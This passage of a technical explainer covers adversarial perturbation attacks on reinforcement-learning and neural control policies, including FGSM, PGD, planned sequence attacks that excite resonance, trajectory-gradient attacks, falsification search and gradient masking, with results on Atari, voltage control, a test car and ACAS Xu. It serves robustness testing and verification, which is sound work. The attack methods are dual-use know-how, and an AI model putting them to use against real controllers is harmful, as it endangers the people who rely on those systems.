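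Huang and colleagues avoided this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. They did so only to compute the attack, and the policy still played its top action. With two actions whose Q-values are Q₁ > Q₂, and with p as the softmax probability of the preferred action, the gradient of the loss is

(1 − p)(∇Q₂ − ∇Q₁).

FGSM therefore raises the value of the rejected action relative to the preferred one. The factor 1 − p does not affect the sign of the gradient unless it is so small that the computer stores it as zero. If the Q-values differ by 200, the factor is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Dividing the Q-values by a large enough constant before the softmax restores the gradient.

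**Distance from the clean action.** For a continuous controller, it seems natural to look for the perturbation that changes the action most:

J(δ) = ‖π(y + δ) − π(y)‖².

This loss is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so the clean observation is a minimum, and the slope of the loss there is zero if the policy is smooth. For the policy u = −0.7y, the loss is 0.49δ² and its slope is 0.98δ. FGSM evaluates the slope at δ = 0, so it computes no perturbation. If it starts from δ = 0.001 instead, it finds a positive slope and moves to the edge of the budget. PGD's random start solves the problem in the same way.

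Another solution is to use a target slightly different from the clean action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes such an attack, FGM_C. The attack draws each component of the target at random from within 0.00005 of the clean value, then moves the observation so that the action approaches the target. The distance to the target hardly matters because the attack rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so the target only sets the direction in which the action moves.

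FGM_C chooses its direction at random, so it does not search for the most harmful action. If a controller outputs a single command, that command can only be raised or lowered, and a tester can try both. A robot with several joints has infinitely many possible directions, so a few random draws may miss the dangerous one.

### The Atari experiments of 2017

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO and A3C produce action probabilities, so they need no softmax workaround. For each game and algorithm they trained five policies from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten runs.

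FGSM with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so this budget is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Rounding the attacked input to 8 bits would erase the perturbation, so an attacker using such a small budget needs access to the unrounded numbers that enter the network.

All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and those trained with DQN were generally the most vulnerable. At equal ε, the ℓ1 version of the attack, which changes a few pixels a lot, did the most damage. In one Pong frame it added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

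*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) independently attacked a Pong policy trained with A3C and compared FGSM with random noise, drawn for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. Noise with β = 0.02 had little effect, but β = 0.05 severely reduced the score. FGSM succeeded with ε = 0.001, a twentieth of the noise level the policy tolerated. A twentyfold advantage is plausible because the policy's input had 42 × 42 pixels, and for a linear function of that many inputs, FGSM's advantage over random signs could reach a factor of 42.

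They also varied the timing, keeping ε at 0.001.

| When the attacker perturbs the image | Result |
|---|---|
| Every frame | Effective |
| Every tenth frame, with clean frames in between | Not very effective |
| Every frame, with a new perturbation only every tenth frame | As effective as a new one every time |
| Only when the policy expects a high reward | Very effective |

For the last row, the attacker used the value function, a network output that estimates future reward from the current frame, and attacked only when the estimate exceeded 1.4. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for attacking every tenth frame, but it worked much better because the perturbations came when the policy was about to score. The average size of a policy's response to FGSM therefore does not determine how much harm an attack can do. Later methods plan perturbations over many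 steps.

### Transfer between policies

An attacker without the policy's weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute policy and hope that it works on the target. Huang and colleagues tested substitutes trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights, and substitutes trained with a different algorithm. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the target. Even so, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered the score significantly in most games, especially with larger budgets. The ℓ1 attack remained almost as effective in most combinations.

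*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for Breakout, another Atari game. The table shows average scores over ten runs. PPO is a more recent algorithm related to TRPO.

| Algorithm of the target | No attack | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 |
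| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 |

FGSM reduced the policies to about a tenth of their normal score with access to the weights, and to about a third through a substitute. He and colleagues suggest that the substitute's gradients do not match the way the target makes decisions, and that the perturbations fit the substitute too closely. On simulated physical tasks with continuous actions, FGSM worked fairly well with access to the weights but also lost much of its effect through a substitute, especially on a humanoid, a pendulum and a walking robot.

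### Measurements on control tasks in 2026

Many controllers have far fewer inputs than an Atari policy, and their actions are often continuous.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together, to train a policy for the running robot HalfCheetah. It tested perturbation lengths from 0 to 0.2, which is at most about 0.05 per coordinate if the perturbation is spread evenly. Policies fine-tuned against one attack strength did well at that strength but much less well at strengths far above or below it, so testing a controller at a single strength can be misleading.

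The benchmark by Mohan, Kriegl and Schön covers LunarLander, which has 8 observed quantities, and a simulated motorway, which has 25. They averaged the reward over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided the average by the reward without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss of reward. Each figure summarises 600 episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
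| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| Motorway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| Motorway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Motorway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 |

The SAC policy for LunarLander lost 3% of its reward under FGSM and 41% under PGD. A tester who ran only FGSM would have judged it almost immune. A gap this wide is a reason to check the loss, since a gradient that vanishes at the clean observation would also make FGSM weak.

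PGD was weaker than FGSM against DQN on the same task. FGSM always moves each coordinate to the edge of the perturbation budget. In this benchmark PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 each, so it reaches the edge only in coordinates where the gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

The PPO policy on the motorway scored 1.000 under every attack. It also scored 1.000 with every defence in the benchmark, including some that distorted the observations enough to ruin the performance of other policies. The most likely explanation is that its actions hardly depended on the observations.

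#### Voltage control

The study of voltage control uses a standard model of a distribution network with 123 buses, the nodes where lines and loads connect. A DQN-type policy sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. The attacker can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, where 1 is the nominal voltage and the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. The table gives results over 50 test days for a policy without adversarial training.

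| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations per hour | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
| Average fall in the chosen action's Q-value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Share of readings changed by the full 0.1 | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

FGSM reduced the reward more, but PGD caused almost twice as many voltage violations. The reward also penalizes power losses and switching equipment too often, so a policy can lose reward without letting the voltage leave its range. An operator would probably care more about the violations than the reward.

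#### Trajectory prediction

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran their attacks on a full-size test car at three road crossings. Three different networks received 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 time steps. The attacks could change each input number by at most 0.05, and PGD took 10 steps of 0.01.

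Without an attack, the predicted end point was less than 0.1 metres off. FGSM raised this error to about 1.9 metres in eight of the nine combinations of network and crossing, and to 2.95 metres in the ninth. PGD raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres.

The difference may be partly due to the loss, which is the mean squared error of the predicted positions. The clean predictions were almost perfect, so the attack started close to a minimum. FGSM therefore took its direction from an error of a few centimetres, whereas PGD could update its direction as the error grew. An attacker on the road would not know the car's future path and might use the clean prediction instead, in which case the gradient would be zero at the start.

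The budget is also hard to interpret physically because Mohan and colleagues applied it to the input values without rescaling them. A change of 0.05 is a small error in a lane position measured in metres, but the input also contains flags that can only be 0 or 1, and no real sensor fault would produce a flag of 0.95.

The network ran on live data in a moving car, but the test was open-loop because the network's predictions never reached the controls. The errors of several metres are therefore in the network's output, not in the car's position.

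### Reward, safety and stability

These experiments measure game scores, rewards, limit violations and prediction errors. A controller can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When Fan and colleagues attacked a controller in a driving simulator, its average reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest attack budget, but the number of time steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode.

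Total violation counts can also be misleading when an attack ends runs early. In a task where a simulated drone flies in circles, the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94% as the attack budget increased. The drone broke the safety rule more often per step, but the total number of violations fell because the runs were shorter.

None of the measures tests stability. An Atari game has no equilibrium to return to, and HalfCheetah rewards running, so a policy that brought the robot to rest would fail. Voltage control comes closer because it has a target value, but the simulation recalculates the voltages each hour from the loads and equipment settings. The study uses "voltage stability" to mean that voltages stay within limits, and does not examine whether the system returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance.

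Reward may not reveal instability even when the plant has a clear equilibrium. In the earlier one-variable plant, with u = −0.7y and the action limited to a size of 1, only states between −5 and 5 converge to zero. If a run's score is the sum of −x² over the initial state and the next 20 steps, a run from x = 4.99 scores about −503 and one from x = 5.01 scores about −548. The scores differ by less than 10%, although only the first run converges. An attack with ε = 0.1 changes neither score, because the action stays at its limit throughout both runs, where the gradient is zero.

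## How feedback carries a perturbation through time

Perturbing one observation changes the controller's action at that step, which changes the next state and, through feedback, every state after it. An attacker who runs FGSM separately at each step chooses each perturbation for its effect on a loss at that step, so the resulting sequence can be far from the most harmful one.

Take the one-variable plant again, now with the gain k = 2.1, just below the limit of 2.2 at which the loop stops being asymptotically stable. The policy receives x[t] + δ[t] instead of x[t], so

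x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] − 2.1(x[t] + δ[t]) = −0.9x[t] − 2.1δ[t].

Suppose the state starts at zero and the attacker wants it as high as possible after two steps. An attacker who looks one step ahead chooses δ[0] = −ε, which gives x[1] = 2.1ε. The same choice at the second step gives x[2] = −1.89ε + 2.1ε = 0.21ε, because the loop has reversed the first push. An attacker who plans both steps starts with δ[0] = +ε, the worst choice for raising x[1], which gives x[1] = −2.1ε. The loop reverses this to +1.89ε and δ[1] = −ε adds 2.1ε, so x[2] = 3.99ε, which is 19 times as far as the one-step attacker moves the state.

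The one-step attack would work in this example with a better loss. If the attacker maximizes the distance from zero, |x[t+1]|, each perturbation takes the sign of the current state, which changes at every step, so the perturbations alternate as they should. With more state variables, looking one step ahead can fail completely. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) uses a standard model of a cart that balances a pole, in which the force on the cart changes the velocities at the next step and the pole's angle only at the step after that. The derivative of the next angle with respect to the current perturbation is therefore zero, so FGSM with the next angle as its loss adds no perturbation.

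### FGSM on a whole sequence

In a linear closed loop, the effects of separate perturbations simply add up. Let z be the quantity that the attacker wants to push, such as the pole's angle, and suppose that the attacker can perturb one sensor reading. Write φ[j] for the change in z that a perturbation of size 1 causes j steps later. The list φ[1], φ[2], φ[3] and so on is the loop's impulse response. After T steps,

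z[T] = z₀[T] + φ[T]δ[0] + φ[T−1]δ[1] + … + φ[1]δ[T−1],

where z₀[T] is the value without an attack. If the loop is x[t+1] = Ax[t] + bδ[t] and z = c·x, then φ[j] = c·Aʲ⁻¹b. For the one-variable loop with k = 2.1, the response is −2.1, 1.89, −1.70, 1.53 and so on, with each value −0.9 times the one before.

The attacker can now treat the T perturbations as a single input with T coordinates and use z[T] as the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to δ[s] is φ[T−s], so FGSM gives

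δ[s] = ε · sign(φ[T−s]).

This is the sign of the impulse response in reverse order, counted back from the final step. The loss is a linear function of the sequence, so FGSM is exact. It raises z[T] by

ε(|φ[1]| + |φ[2]| + … + |φ[T]|),

and no other sequence within the budget can raise it further. If the attacker can perturb several readings, the formula applies to each one separately.

As T grows, the total for a stable loop approaches ε‖φ‖₁, the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the whole impulse response. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, note that this norm determines a system's peak gain, the largest factor by which it can amplify the peak of its input. The H∞ norm instead determines the gain in root-mean-square size, which suits a limit on the average power of a disturbance. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) gives upper and lower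 bounds on the part of the infinite sum that a finite calculation leaves out, so engineers can compute the peak gain to any accuracy they want. For k = 2.1, a 20-step attack achieves 88% of the limit ε‖φ‖₁, and a 50-step attack achieves 99.5%.

FGSM on a single observation requires only the policy, but the sequence attack also requires knowledge of the plant, because it uses the impulse response of the whole loop. The attacker must also choose in advance when the deviation should peak, since the sign of each perturbation depends on how many steps remain until then. In a linear loop the slopes do not depend on the state, so the attacker can compute the whole sequence without knowing the plant's initial state.

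Control theorists studied the same problem without neural networks, under the name Bulgakov's problem. The task is to find the largest deviation that a bounded disturbance can cause in a linear system. *On maximal deviation of linear system* (Zhermolenko, 2012) gives an analytical solution for the size of the final state. The worst disturbance is a relay signal, which stays at one end of its permitted range and jumps to the other when a switching function changes sign. FGSM's perturbations have the same form, with the reversed impulse response as the switching function.

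### Constant and alternating errors

Suppose that the sensor in the k = 2.1 loop always reads too high by ε. The state settles where x = −0.9x − 2.1ε, which is −2.1ε/1.9, or about 1.1ε below zero. Now let the error alternate between +ε and −ε. Each perturbation adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the size of the state approaches

2.1ε / (1 − 0.9) = 21ε.

The two errors have the same size at every step, but in the long run one moves the state 19 times as far as the other. The table compares several gains, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the state when a coin flip decides the sign of each error.

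| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | Constant error | Worst sequence | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0ε | 3.0ε | 0.7ε |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4ε | 1.4ε | 0.8ε |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 1.7 | −0.5 | 1.1ε | 3.4ε | 2.0ε |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 1.1ε | 21ε | 4.8ε |

For gains up to 1.2, the impulse response never changes sign, so a constant error is the worst sequence. Above 1.2, the policy overcorrects and the response alternates in sign, so the effects of a constant error partly cancel.

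When FGSM uses the action as its loss, it produces a constant error in this loop, shifting every reading by ε in the same direction. Under this attack, the state settles at 1.105ε for k = 2.1 and 1.133ε for k = 1.7, so k = 2.1 is the best gain in the table by this measure. But it is also the gain closest to instability and by far the most vulnerable to an alternating error.

Planning over time can also increase an attack's advantage over random noise. One-step FGSM has little advantage over random signs on a controller with few sensors, but a sequence attack has more coordinates to perturb at every time step. With a single sensor, the attacker can perturb 1,000 coordinates over 1,000 steps, though the size of the advantage depends on how slowly the impulse response fades. For k = 2.1, it approaches 21/4.8, or about 4.4.

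### A designed attack on a cart-pole

Wang and colleagues tried a sequence attack on a neural policy that balances a pole. The network had 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and they trained it with PPO for two million steps. Many of the policies they trained earned a perfect reward over the training horizon but eventually became unstable in longer simulations. To get a more stable policy, they changed the reward to penalise deviations and large actions.

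The attacker could alter only the reading of the pole's angle. Perturbations and deviations are in units of 0.014 degrees, so attack level 5 allows an error of 0.07 degrees in each reading.

A neural network is not linear, so the loop has no single impulse response. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the policy with a linear approximation, which network verification tools can provide. They computed the impulse response of the resulting loop and applied the sign formula to it to get a sequence of perturbations. This sequence may not be the worst one, because the linear approximation does not match the policy exactly. They then simulated the attack with the neural policy and a linearised model of the plant.

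| Perturbation at level 5 | Steps | Largest deviation of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000,000 | 5.2 (0.07 degrees) |
| Designed | 2,500 | 31.4 (0.44 degrees) |

The deviations in the random run had a standard deviation of 1.1. Wang and colleagues note that a tester who saw only this run might put the chance of exceeding 5.2 at one in a million and declare larger deviations safe to ignore. The designed attack produced a deviation about 29 standard deviations from zero in 50 seconds of simulated time. A longer random test would be very unlikely to produce one close to that size.

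The attack excites a resonance. After a disturbance, the loop oscillates at its natural frequency. The designed perturbation switches sign in time with this oscillation, so each push adds to the previous ones, whereas random pushes mostly cancel.

In the experiment, the loop amplified the error but stayed bounded. The pole tilted by less than half a degree, about six times the error in the reading, and did not fall. Wang and colleagues compared their attack with random noise and did not test FGSM at each step. For the linear approximation of the policy, FGSM on the action would have held the error constant, and a constant error excites an oscillation poorly. At attack levels below 1, the designed sequence reached the upper limit that the same paper proves for all sequences, so no attack at those levels could have had a larger effect.

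### Gradients through a simulated trajectory

When the plant or the policy is nonlinear, the effect of a perturbation depends on the state in which it arrives. In that case, the attacker can differentiate a simulation of the whole run. A[t] is the matrix of derivatives of x[t+1] with respect to x[t], including the path through the policy, and B[t] is the matrix of derivatives of x[t+1] with respect to δ[t]. The symbol ᵀ denotes the transpose. For a loss J that depends on the final state, the attack works as follows.

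1. Simulate the closed loop for T steps without perturbations, and store the states.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the final state, λ[T] = ∇J(x[T]).
3. Work backwards through the run with λ[t] = A[t]ᵀλ[t+1].
4. Set δ[t] = ε · sign(B[t]ᵀλ[t+1]) at every step.

The vector λ[t] measures how strongly the final loss responds to a change in the state at time step t. If the loss also includes terms from earlier time steps, the third step of the procedure adds the gradient of each time step's term. In a linear loop, A and B are constant, and the procedure gives the sign of the reversed impulse response.

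In a nonlinear loop, the result is only a first-order approximation around the unperturbed run. The attacker can improve it with PGD, which changes all the perturbations at once and simulates the loop again after each small step.

Without a backward pass, the attacker could nudge each perturbation in turn and rerun the simulation, which would take more than 2,500 runs for a sequence as long as the one on the cart-pole. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of simulators that provide derivatives, that a backward pass takes only about as long as a small, fixed number of simulations, however many quantities the attacker varies.

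The backward pass takes memory because it needs the states of the forward run in reverse order. Checkpointing, a common way to reduce this, stores only some of the states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. For a run of T steps, storing about √T states, or 50 when T is 2,500, requires a constant number of extra forward passes. The states of a cart-pole take up almost no memory, but those of a fluid or soft-material simulation may not fit. If the policy uses a camera, the attacker also needs derivatives of the image with respect to the plant's state.

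### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient for an early perturbation contains a product of matrices A[t], one for each later step. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the behaviour of such products to the eigenvalues of the matrices. If the matrix is the same at every step, the gradient shrinks exponentially when all eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1 and can grow exponentially when any has a magnitude above 1.

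Shrinking gradients do little harm to a sequence attack on a stable linear loop. For k = 2.1, a perturbation applied 50 steps before the last one has about 0.5% of the last one's effect on the final state. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still finds the right direction, and an error in such an early perturbation would hardly matter.

In a nonlinear simulation, the gradient can be zero even when a dangerous perturbation exists. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses flying towards a wall and differentiated the contact energy with respect to the launch speed. For five of the 60 speeds they tried, the chain did not reach the wall in time, so the derivative was exactly zero. An attacker trying to steer a robot into an obstacle would have the same problem if they used the contact force as the loss. Using the distance to the obstacle instead would usually give a usable gradient.

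Growing gradients are harder to handle. Metz and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot with a randomised neural policy and differentiated its loss with respect to the policy's weights. The loss was smooth when averaged over the policy's random choices, but the variance of the gradients from individual runs grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging the gradients over many runs reduces the variance, but the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. An attack differentiates with respect to the observations instead of the weights, but its gradient contains the same product of matrices.

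Researchers can measure this sensitivity with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such exponents to estimate how chaotically trained policies behave. It also cites a theorem on the total discounted reward, in which each step's reward has a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight. When the plant and the reward have bounded slopes, the total's slope with respect to the policy's parameters is bounded only if the exponent is below minus the logarithm of that fraction. With a typical fraction of 0.99, the distance between trajectories must grow by less than about 1% per step on average.

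A gradient can also become unreliable without growing noticeably. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient for another chain of masses in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, then compared the two results using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Simulated steps | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above 0.999 |
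| 80 | 0.79 |
| 160 | 0.64 |
| 320 | 0.48 |

The loss differed by only about 0.02% between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding had slightly shifted the simulated trajectory, and the gradient was far more sensitive to that shift than the loss was. The chain had no neural controller, and the number of steps before the gradients diverge will vary between simulators. Comparing the gradients at both precisions is still useful for sequence attacks, because FGSM depends entirely on the gradient's direction. If the two gradients disagree, a failed attack provides little evidence that the controller is robust.

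Long simulations also produce jagged losses. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) varied one weight in the policy of a simulated humanoid and plotted the reward over 1,000 steps. The curve had many peaks and sudden jumps, partly because some runs ended early. Simple gradient methods easily get stuck on such a curve.

One remedy from policy training is to differentiate through only a short stretch of the simulation. Short Horizon Actor Critic, which *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses, simulates N steps with full derivatives and uses a learned critic to estimate the reward after that. An attacker could minimise the sum of the N-step reward and the critic's estimate. This attack would lie between a one-step attack through the critic and one that uses the gradient through the whole run, and it would depend on the critic's accuracy for everything beyond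 N steps. In simulations with stiff contacts, even these short-stretch gradients can vary sharply with individual collisions.

### Gradient search for violated requirements

Engineers often state requirements on a system's whole trajectory, such as "the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35". Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, search for inputs that violate such requirements. They write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. Existing software then computes a margin for any simulated run, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it.

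The margin depends on one critical moment t* and one critical point z*, for example the moment when the pressure comes closest to its limit and the nearest value beyond the limit. Yaghoubi and Fainekos reduce the squared distance

½‖x(t*) − z*‖².

The method computes λ backwards from t*, as in the trajectory attack, and uses it to change the input at every earlier moment. It uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, clips the input to its permitted range, and simulates again. It can adjust the initial state in the same way. It needs only linear approximations of the closed loop along the run, which the modelling software Simulink can supply, so it works without the plant's equations or the network's architecture.

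The main test was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, with the pressure requirement described above. The search could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01, so it disturbed the plant directly rather than the network's readings. Each method had 50 runs of up to 60 seconds of computing time. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input to escape local optima.

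| Search method | Runs that found a violation | Average number of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Gradient search on its own also failed. Started from three different constant flows, it reduced the margin from around 0.2 to less than 0.0004 but never below zero. It found a violation only after random search supplied a good starting point, so a tester who had used either method alone might have passed the controller.

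On a second, simpler plant, the gradient search found an input that violated the requirement without help from another method. A signal had to settle below 0.1 within seven seconds of rising through zero, and the input broke this requirement by less than a millionth, which is too little to matter in practice.

### The smallest noise that causes a failure

The attacks so far maximize damage within a fixed budget. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for the smallest budget that lets an attacker cause a failure. It measures each perturbation as a percentage of the sensor's range and defines the noise of a sequence as its largest perturbation.

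Their method applies to policies that choose from a short list of actions, and it builds a tree of possible runs.

1. Start from a given state and find the action that the network chooses without noise. This branch needs a noise level of zero.
2. For every other action, find the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose it. A network verifier checks whether a given amount of noise is enough, and repeated checks narrow the amount down.
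3. Follow the unexplored branch that needs the least noise, and repeat the first two steps from the state it leads to.
4. Stop at the first run that ends in a failure.

The search would have found any failing run with less noise earlier, so the first one it finds has the minimum noise for that starting state. This guarantee holds only for runs up to the chosen length, and only to the precision of the second step, which was 0.01% of the sensor's range. The method does not use gradients, so vanishing and exploding gradients do not affect it.

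One of their test systems was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in a version that uses neural networks to choose among five turning commands. Here they ran the search backwards, from a collision (defined as coming within 500 feet) to an earlier safe state. The smallest noise that led to a collision was about 0.6% of each sensor's range, which is an error of 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft and about 2.3 degrees in each angle. That is the minimum over the collision states they sampled, so an unsampled state might need less.

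None of the failures that Krish and colleagues found in the four systems they tested came from a perturbation at a single step. Most of the failing runs for ACAS Xu needed noise in more than three quarters of their steps. The largest perturbation tended to come close to the failure for ACAS Xu and the cart-pole, but often came at the start for a lunar lander and a formation flight.

On the cart-pole, with runs of up to 15 steps, the minimum noise was 1.6%. A PGD attack that strikes when the policy strongly prefers one action first succeeded at 14.7%. An attack by a second neural network, trained to choose perturbations that lower the run's total reward, first succeeded at 1.65%. The PGD attack chose each perturbation for its effect on the current action, whereas the trained attacker took later consequences into account. The number of perturbed steps does not explain why the PGD attack needed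 more noise, since it usually perturbed about eight steps and some of the minimum-noise runs needed only six.

The tree search takes more computation as the number of actions grows, because every state in the tree can have a branch for each action. A policy with continuous actions has infinitely many possible actions, so for the formation flight, Krish and colleagues replaced the continuous rudder and throttle commands with 16 combinations and trained a policy on those. When they applied the noise sequences they had found to the original continuous policy, the two aircraft came close but never collided.

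## Why surviving the attack does not bound the worst case

A tester relying on the PGD attack in the cart-pole experiment would have estimated the smallest harmful noise at 14.7% of the sensor's range, but the tree search found a failure at 1.6%. An attack can err only by overestimating the smallest harmful noise, because it tries only some of the perturbations that the budget allows and may miss the worst one.

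### Lower and upper bounds

Write D(δ) for the damage that a perturbation does, such as the largest deviation of the state during a run, and D* for the greatest damage that any perturbation within the budget can do. If an attack returns the perturbation δ̂, then

D(δ̂) ≤ D*.

The attack gives a lower bound on the worst damage, D*. A safety claim needs an upper bound, D* ≤ L for some acceptable limit L, and no number of failed attacks can establish one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one success.

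To see how FGSM can miss, add a small ripple to the policy for the one-variable plant:

u = −0.7y + 0.02 sin(50y).

Suppose the true reading is y = 0, the budget is ε = 0.1 and the attacker wants to raise the action. The ripple never shifts the action by more than 0.02, but at y = 0 it changes the slope from −0.7 to +0.3. FGSM therefore raises the reading by 0.1, and the action falls to −0.089. Lowering the reading by 0.1 would have raised the action to +0.089.

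Bounding each term separately gives an upper bound on the action. The first term can add at most 0.07 and the ripple at most 0.02, so no perturbation within the budget can raise the action above 0.09. The Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in the input, gives a looser bound. It is 1.7 here, so the action can move by at most 0.17. Both bounds hold for every reading in the range, including those that no attack tried.

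PGD also fails if it starts at zero. With small steps, it stops near y = 0.016, where the slope is zero and the action is only 0.003. From a random starting point, it has about a 42% chance of reaching the worst reading, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is less than 1%.

The ripple also affects stability in a way that the failed attack does not reveal. Near zero the closed-loop factor is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the equilibrium is unstable, and a state that starts slightly off zero settles about 0.04 to one side of it.

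### Gradients that mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when harmful inputs exist but a network's gradients are useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues studied the cases in which a defence's design causes this, and developed a way around each.

| Cause | Example in a controller | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| An operation without a useful derivative | Rounding of sensor readings | Run the real operation forwards, but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
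| Randomness | Noise added before the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation | An optimisation loop that cleans up the observation | Change variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop |

Rounding is common in digital control. Suppose the policy u = −0.7y first rounds its reading to the nearest 0.1. The rounded reading is constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero and FGSM adds no perturbation. Yet raising the reading by 0.1 changes the action by 0.07. If the attacker ignores the rounding only when computing the gradient, the slope is −0.7 again and FGSM finds the perturbation.

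A limit on the action has the same effect. If the action is limited to a magnitude of 1 and the reading is 1.5, the policy outputs −1.05 but the motor delivers −1. The gradient through the limit is zero, but lowering the reading by 0.2 weakens the action to −0.91. Ignoring the limit in the gradient calculation also solves this.

Athalye and colleagues tried their techniques on nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, under the limits on the attacker that the defences' designers had chosen. These defences had looked strong against iterative attacks, so replacing FGSM with PGD does not remove the problem.

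### Networks trained against one-step attacks

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone intending it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how this happens when the training data include one-step attacks. Training can lower the loss on the attacked inputs either by making the network robust to every perturbation in the box or by making the loss so curved near the data that the one-step attack picks poor perturbations.

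The evidence came from Inception v3, a large image classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a one-step variant of FGSM. This variant moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images with a budget of 16 on a brightness scale of 256 levels.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
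|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

After training, the network's gradient no longer pointed towards the harmful inputs, so the first row overstates how much more robust the network had become. Perturbations computed on a different network did more damage than those computed from its own gradient, and a random first step worked better than a gradient step. Its average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, so it had not become flat near the data.

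Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. In the same study, a digit classifier trained this way was over 90% accurate against the attack it was trained on but 18% accurate against PGD with 20 steps.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the sudden form of this failure, in which accuracy under PGD falls to 0% during FGSM training, even on the training data. The paper presents settings in which FGSM training works. For the others, it suggests checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses, as a partial remedy.

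Later work examined why a random start helps and how far.

- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that training with random starts still overfitted after about 15,000 batches. FGSM without random starts stayed robust if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse, which suggests that the ability to recover matters more than the random start.
- *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations, for which the linear approximation is more accurate. With a budget of 16/255, random-start training reached 22.2% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.
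- *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 random starts only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.
- *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found no collapse with a small step of 4/255, and more frequent collapse with large steps from the clean input.

The refined one-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark show that one-step adversarial training can make a network robust. But a network can survive the attack it trained on either because it is robust or because of gradient masking, so FGSM is least informative for a network trained on FGSM.

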